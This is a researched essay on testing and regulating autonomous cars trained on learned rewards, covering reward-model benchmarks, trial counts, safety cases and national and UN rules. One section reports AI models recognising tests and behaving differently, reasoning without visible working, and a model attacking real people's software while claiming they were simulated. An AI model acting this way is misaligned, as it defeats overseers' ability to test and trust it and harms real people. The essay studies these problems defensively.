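The check is even more revealing for a reward learned from comparisons. Suppose 73% of raters prefer a successful trip to staying parked, and 99% prefer staying parked to a crash. A Bradley-Terry fit would score the trip 1 point above staying parked and the crash 4.6 points below it. With 10 km trips, a policy trained on those scores would accept a crash every 51 km. For the policy to accept no more than one crash per million kilometres, the crash would have to score about 100,000 points below staying parked. Raters' choices can't produce such a gap, because even at 14 points only about one rater in a million would choose the crash. The developer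 would have to ask people about risks directly, or set a separate limit on the risk of a crash.

### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers of language models compare reward models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases with known better and worse answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built one, *RewardBench 2*, from 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The best model listed averaged 84.1%. Scores correlated strongly with performance in best-of-N and also gave useful information about reinforcement learning. But a policy could turn out much worse if its reward model came from a different family of language models than the policy did, so developers can't simply choose the highest-scoring reward model.

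Other researchers found a looser connection. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. *R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models that scored similarly on three benchmarks and were each used to train the same small language model. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of coding, science and other skills while the other collapsed.

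Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the speed of training also depends on how far apart the scores are for the actions the policy is likely to take. Suppose a car nearly always chooses between two manoeuvres, and the reward model ranks them correctly but scores them almost equally. Training will then hardly change the car's behaviour. A much less accurate reward model that separates the likely actions more widely can raise the true reward faster. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because different policies are likely to take different actions.

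The danger of slow training is that a developer may respond by optimising harder, which gives rare scoring errors more influence. Benchmarks also use answers from other systems, whereas a reward model in training has to score the actions of the policy being trained. Developers could address both problems by measuring the reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores on that policy's actions, and measuring again as the policy changes.

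One part of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues would transfer well to moral judgements. It contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, by a gap larger than the differences among the right answers. A driving benchmark could include crashes that differ only in a pedestrian's sex or status, and compare the differences among their scores with the gap between the scores for hitting someone and stopping in time. Even a small difference would matter if the car used best-of-N, which depends only on the order of the scores.

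### Testing the trained policy

Testing the reward can't establish what a policy will do, so developers also have to test the policy. They can show its behaviour to raters whose judgements weren't used in training. These raters can reveal that the policy has learned the original raters' quirks or the reward model's errors. However, they may share a bias with the original raters, and they need a full view of the behaviour and enough time to judge it. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues were also new to the models, yet they accepted more wrong answers after RLHF than before it.

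Fresh raters who watch random clips are likely to miss a rare fault. If a car does something unacceptable in one drive out of 1,000, a random sample of 300 drives has a 74% chance of containing no example. A developer could instead select moments for them to review in which the trained policy does something the base policy seldom did, since optimisation has made those behaviours more common. Showing both policies in the same scene, without revealing which is which, would help raters judge the change.

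Scenario search looks for failures automatically. The tester describes a scene by a set of numbers, such as a cyclist's speed and the time when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. An algorithm changes these numbers, reruns the simulation, and keeps the changes that reduce the smallest gap between the car and any person. It can find a dangerous combination far sooner than random driving would. Some results will be useless because no driver could avoid the collision, for example when a pedestrian steps out a metre ahead. Running a careful reference policy in the same scenes helps separate these from real faults.

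The search needs a measurable kind of failure. A search for collisions can use distance, but no sensor measures whether a choice was fair. For moral errors, an algorithm could look for scenes in which the reward model gives a high score to a manoeuvre that the simulator records as harmful, then pass them to people to judge. A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence of safety, since it may have missed the scenes where failures occur.

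Safety benchmarks for robots give every policy the same tasks and count harmful events. They also need to separate kinds of failure and report task success, because a robot that never moves will cause few accidents. A benchmark that recorded only success would have ranked the robot trained on Robometer above the untrained one.

Some tests for robots that use language models ask questions about hazards, which is a poor substitute for observing behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a language model that had tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In simulated versions of the test, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

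### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a policy fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, a tester needs enough clean trials that a policy with exactly that failure rate would have only a 5% chance of producing them:

(1 − 0.000001)^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 2,996,000

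Ruling out a failure rate above p takes about 3/p clean trials when p is small. So 120 clean attempts by a physical robot rule out only failure rates above about 2.5%, and 512 in simulation rule out those above about 0.6%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean trials, or 5.7 years at one a minute without a break. If one trial fails, the total required rises to about 4.7 million.

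Even a failure rate of one in a million trials may be too high. If each trial is one decision and a car makes one decision per second, the car would fail once every 278 hours of driving on average. The calculation also assumes that the trials match the conditions of use and that the policy stays the same. If the developer retrains the policy, the old trials no longer bound its failure rate.

Simulators can run millions of trials, but they measure the failure rate only in the simulator. Testing mainly dangerous scenes can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a certain kind of emergency arises in one trip out of 10,000, and the car is known to be safe on all other trips. Showing that it fails in fewer than one emergency in 100 then takes only 299 trials without a failure, and keeps the overall rate below one in a million trips. This saving depends on both assumptions. If the emergency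 is ten times as common as the tester thinks, the overall failure rate could be ten times as high.

The raters or software checking the trials must also recognise each moral failure. If they miss half of the failures, three million apparently clean trials show only that the failure rate is below two in a million.

### When the system recognises the test

These calculations are useful only if the system behaves in tests as it will in use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that language models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI summarises its recent results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on those results, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test.

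A model that considers whether it is being tested may not behave any differently as a result. Anthropic looked for such a change in its own audits by examining the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, this activity suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

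If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, the test will underestimate the failure rate. But Järviniemi and colleagues studied a model that often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was attacking were part of a simulation. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A robot whose controller makes the same mistake could injure someone in a real kitchen.

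Testers can't rely on a model's written output to show whether it has recognised a test. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working, including some that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models that AISI tested was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down could presumably recognise a test in the same way. Testers could instead run the same task with and without signs that it is a test, such as placeholder names or an unusually tidy file system, and compare the model's behaviour.

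Most driving policies do not represent whether they are being tested, but they may still behave differently in a simulator because its images differ from those of a real camera. A developer can measure this by recreating recorded drives in the simulator and comparing the policy's choices at the same moments in both. There may be no recordings of the rarest emergencies, however.

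## Safety cases, standards and law

Since no practical number of trials can show that a car's rarest choices are acceptable, its maker has to combine test results with other evidence, including how engineers trained it. The maker can do this in a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. Because the argument covers only that environment, a good safety case for a slow shuttle on a campus does not justify letting it onto a motorway.

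### A safety case for a car trained on ratings

The main claim in the safety case might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk to anyone when it drives itself in one city in dry weather. Supporting claims would cover the brakes, sensors and software, as for any automated car. A maker who trained the car on human judgements would need at least six more supporting claims.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
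| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters saw everything that mattered | Raters give similar scores when they see the full scene | Scores fall once raters can see behind the car |
| Raters would stand by their answers | Answers hold up on another day, with the default reversed, and with an "equal treatment" option | Preferences vanish when raters can choose indifference |
| The maker chose how to combine the answers | A stated voting rule, with reasons | Dropping an unpopular option changes the winner |
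| The reward is right about dangerous actions | Labelled failures score below the alternatives | A particular kind of failure scores above them |
| Training did not make a rare harm common | Counts of named harms before and after training | A harm grows more than it does under a reward measured by the simulator |
| The trained car behaves acceptably and lawfully | Scenario search, new raters and clean trials | A failure that nobody can explain |

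The main claim depends on all six. If the maker is 95% sure of each and the doubts are independent, it should be only 74% sure that all six are true.

The first three claims are about the raters and the voting rule, so a reward model's accuracy in predicting raters' choices does not support them. Mbrice and colleagues' crash system would fail on the second claim because they have not published its raters' choices.

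### What the technical standards ask for

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, sets out the topics that a safety case must address. One topic in the extract published by GlobalSpec is the effects of biased or incomplete data, including machine-learning training data. Ratings are training data for a reward model, so a thorough safety case would have to discuss an omission bias that the raters share. But UL says the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, so a maker could record the bias, argue that it is harmless, and still conform.

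Outsiders might never learn what a safety case says about the raters whose moral judgements trained the reward. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that a developer need not reveal any technical information in the case to the public or to a third party. In one form of assessment, the assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Such an audit would confirm that the developer had written something about the raters, without testing whether their judgements were right.

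ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, as when low sun blinds a working camera, and it includes inadequate specification among their causes. A reward that favours steering into a wall because the pictures people judged left out the passenger fits this category well, provided that engineers treat the reward as part of the specification. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 21448 and the older ISO 26262, which covers hardware and software failures, are insufficient for highly automated vehicles, and uses UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap.

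ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. UL Solutions, which sells training on the standard, describes it in *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* as giving guidance on data, safety requirements, assurance arguments and measures after deployment. The standard comes closest to covering the ratings, but much depends on the requirements that the maker derives. Ratings of front-camera footage can satisfy a requirement to predict raters' preferences with 95% accuracy, but probably not a requirement that the car must not force anyone behind it to brake hard.

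All three standards could lead a manufacturer to find an error in a learned moral signal if someone at the company asks the right question, but none of them defines which moral judgements count as errors.

### When the law overrules the raters

German law does settle one such question. In 2017 the federal transport minister's ethics commission published 20 rules for automated driving. When an accident is unavoidable, the ninth rule forbids any distinction between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although under the rule, programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice those who don't.

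A 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act turned part of this into law. A car that drives without a human must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm, with human life as the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The provision contains no rule for weighing the number of people saved against the number sacrificed.

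Visitors to the Moral Machine spared the younger side in roughly 74.5% of choices, averaged over all other factors (a measured preference of 0.49). A Bradley-Terry model would represent this as a gap of 1.07 points. A car that began with no preference would then spare the younger person 96% of the time at β = 3. Its behaviour would match a judgement that many people endorse, but it would break German law.

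The ban has constitutional roots. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court overturned a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because killing innocent passengers to save others would violate the passengers' dignity. On this view, a life has the same worth however many years remain. The opposing argument is that a child who dies loses more than an 80-year-old does, and many people accept similar reasoning when doctors allocate kidneys. That argument is serious and might persuade a legislature, but it does not entitle a carmaker to act on the opinions of self-selected visitors to a website after an elected parliament has decided otherwise.

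Complying is harder with a learned reward than with a written one, because the reward model may learn a weight for age from height or gait even though no engineer specified one. Engineers cannot hide age from the whole car, because it should slow down near children, who are more likely to run into the road. The car may use age to predict what a pedestrian will do, but age must not affect whom it hits. A tester could check that the car chooses the same manoeuvre in pairs of unavoidable crashes that differ only in who is old and who is young.

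Injury statistics could not replace that test, because a car that always hits the older person and a car that picks at random both cause one casualty per crash.

The EU adopted similar requirements in its 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles. They prohibit weighting people by personal characteristics and ranking the protection of people outside the vehicle below that of people inside. So a maker could not lawfully use a preference learned from passengers who wanted the car to protect them first. The rules also require documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users.

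### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its makers designed or adapted it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. When deciding whether a vehicle passes, the minister must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft of the statement in June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), which ran until 9 September. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

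The draft sets the standard at that of careful and competent human drivers, which is higher than that of average drivers because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Two of its ten principles are relevant to a learned moral signal. One is that vehicles should improve safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A car that had learned to pull out in front of motorcyclists would breach this principle, but detecting the breach would require measuring the risk to motorcyclists separately.

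The other principle does apply to data. When an assessment compares a vehicle with human drivers, or uses data derived from them, the data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. This would help with a base policy that imitates drivers. It is less clear whether the principle covers people who rate clips, and careful drivers can also have an omission bias.

The government rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It expects early fleets to be too small for statistically significant results, and crash figures arrive only after the decision to authorise. It relies on observable behaviour instead. People who responded to an earlier consultation listed smooth driving as one sign of a careful driver, but driving smoothly might also be how a car persuades raters that a gap was safe. The draft leaves out explainability,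 on the grounds that other parts of the framework can address it better.

### The United Nations rules

In June 2026 a UN forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The regulations consist of two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. One is for countries such as Britain and Germany, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of this text on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it is not yet in force in late 2026. The other text, a Global Technical Regulation, covers countries such as the United States.

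Both require a safety case, a company system for managing safety, and monitoring after deployment. Session records on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, describe both as relying more on these requirements than on strict pass/fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, says that a driving system must not cause a collision and must aim to reduce the severity of those it can't avoid, but that the text has no quantitative performance requirements. The word "severity" doesn't specify how to compare an injured passenger with an injured cyclist.

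The general standard is again a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for official guidance, would have makers explain how they determine what such a driver would do, but it doesn't favour any one approach. This allows a circular argument. A maker could ask raters what a careful driver would do, train the car on their answers, and then show that it behaves as those raters think a careful driver would. The car would pass even if the raters shared a bias, because the same bias would be in the standard.

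Another UN document, on AI in vehicles, is stricter about changes to a system. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, it treats a retrained system as a new version that needs validation and assessment again. Under that approach, a maker who collects new ratings and retrains can't rely on the old approval.

### European duties on data and objectives

The EU's AI Act has the most direct requirements about training. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also document how people labelled the data, what the system is designed to optimise for, and their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure. A developer who did this honestly for the diagrams without a passenger would have a good chance of noticing the problem.

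These duties mostly do not apply directly to cars. Vehicles remain under their own approval rules, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new ones. The duties do apply to many medical devices, so they could cover an insulin controller trained on patients' or doctors' judgements. Under the original text, they began in August 2026 for stand-alone uses, such as screening job applicants, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Commission's "digital omnibus" package of November 2025 moves those dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

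### The American position

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal standard yet tests how an automated system drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and seek recalls. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, and that its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A recall shows that the driving was wrong, but not whether a sensor, the imitation data or the reward caused it.

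NHTSA wants to define "behavioral competencies" with objective tests, and to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that a maker should be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the transport department is also funding a three-year, $5 million partnership on a national performance standard. The UN text does not automatically bind the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start its own process for incorporating the rules, and must give its reasons in writing if it concludes that it can't.

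The proposed *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would go further by requiring a safety case, which the government could ask to see, for every automated driving system. It would have to include hazard analyses, the maker's criteria for acceptable performance, and an explanation of how the system "anticipates and responds to any potential crash". A maker that used a learned reward to choose between victims would presumably have to say so. But the list does not mention training data or the objective, so a maker could describe the car's response to a crash without describing the raters whose judgements shaped it.

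The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026) reports that the House committee left the bill out of its main transport package, although the package includes a safety-case requirement for autonomous trucks. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

### Should regulators look only at outcomes?

The rules differ in how far they look behind the driving.

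| Rule | What it mainly judges | Does it reach the ratings or the reward? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned US federal tests | Driving in set tests | No |
| SELF DRIVE bill | The maker's safety case | Not by name |
| UN regulations | Safety case, company management, monitoring | Only if the safety case raises them |
| British draft principles | Driving behaviour | Partly, through data from human drivers |
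| German 2021 law | How the system treats lives at risk | It bans one kind of weighting, whatever the source |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Data, design, documentation and performance | Yes, both |

Supporters of outcome-only rules can point out that road users care more about whether a car hits them than about how it was trained. A flawed reward may do no harm if a shield blocks the dangerous actions, and a car trained on the judgements of a carefully chosen panel can still drive badly. Rules about training methods also go out of date, and they reward companies for good paperwork. AAMVA (2026), which represents American vehicle administrators, favoured the UN draft's focus on performance over prescriptive requirements.

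Outcome data can also be informative. The British consultation cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million miles without a human driver, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. It also found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists. If Waymo's reward undervalues cyclists, the effect is evidently small compared with the benefit of a driver that doesn't get tired or drunk.

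The figures are less help with the rarest harms. American drivers kill a cyclist roughly once every three billion miles. A fleet would have to drive about nine billion miles without killing one to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse, and Waymo's cars have driven a little over 200 million in total. The maker would have retrained the car many times before its fleet reached nine billion.

Total injuries can also fall while risk shifts onto one group of road users. For example, a fleet might halve serious injuries from 100 to 50 but double those to cyclists from 5 to 10. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough should include legal, regulatory and broader ethical questions. Regulators could partly address this objection by counting outcomes for each group, as the British draft implies.

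Counting casualties can't address the objection from German law, because hitting the older person every time leaves the total unchanged. Someone has to examine how the system chooses. Regulators could do this without approving training methods or publishing trade secrets. They could ask a maker for what its raters saw, a tally of the raters' choices, the rule for combining those choices, and the car's decisions in pairs of crash scenarios that differ only in who is at risk. A maker that had tested its reward properly would already have this information.
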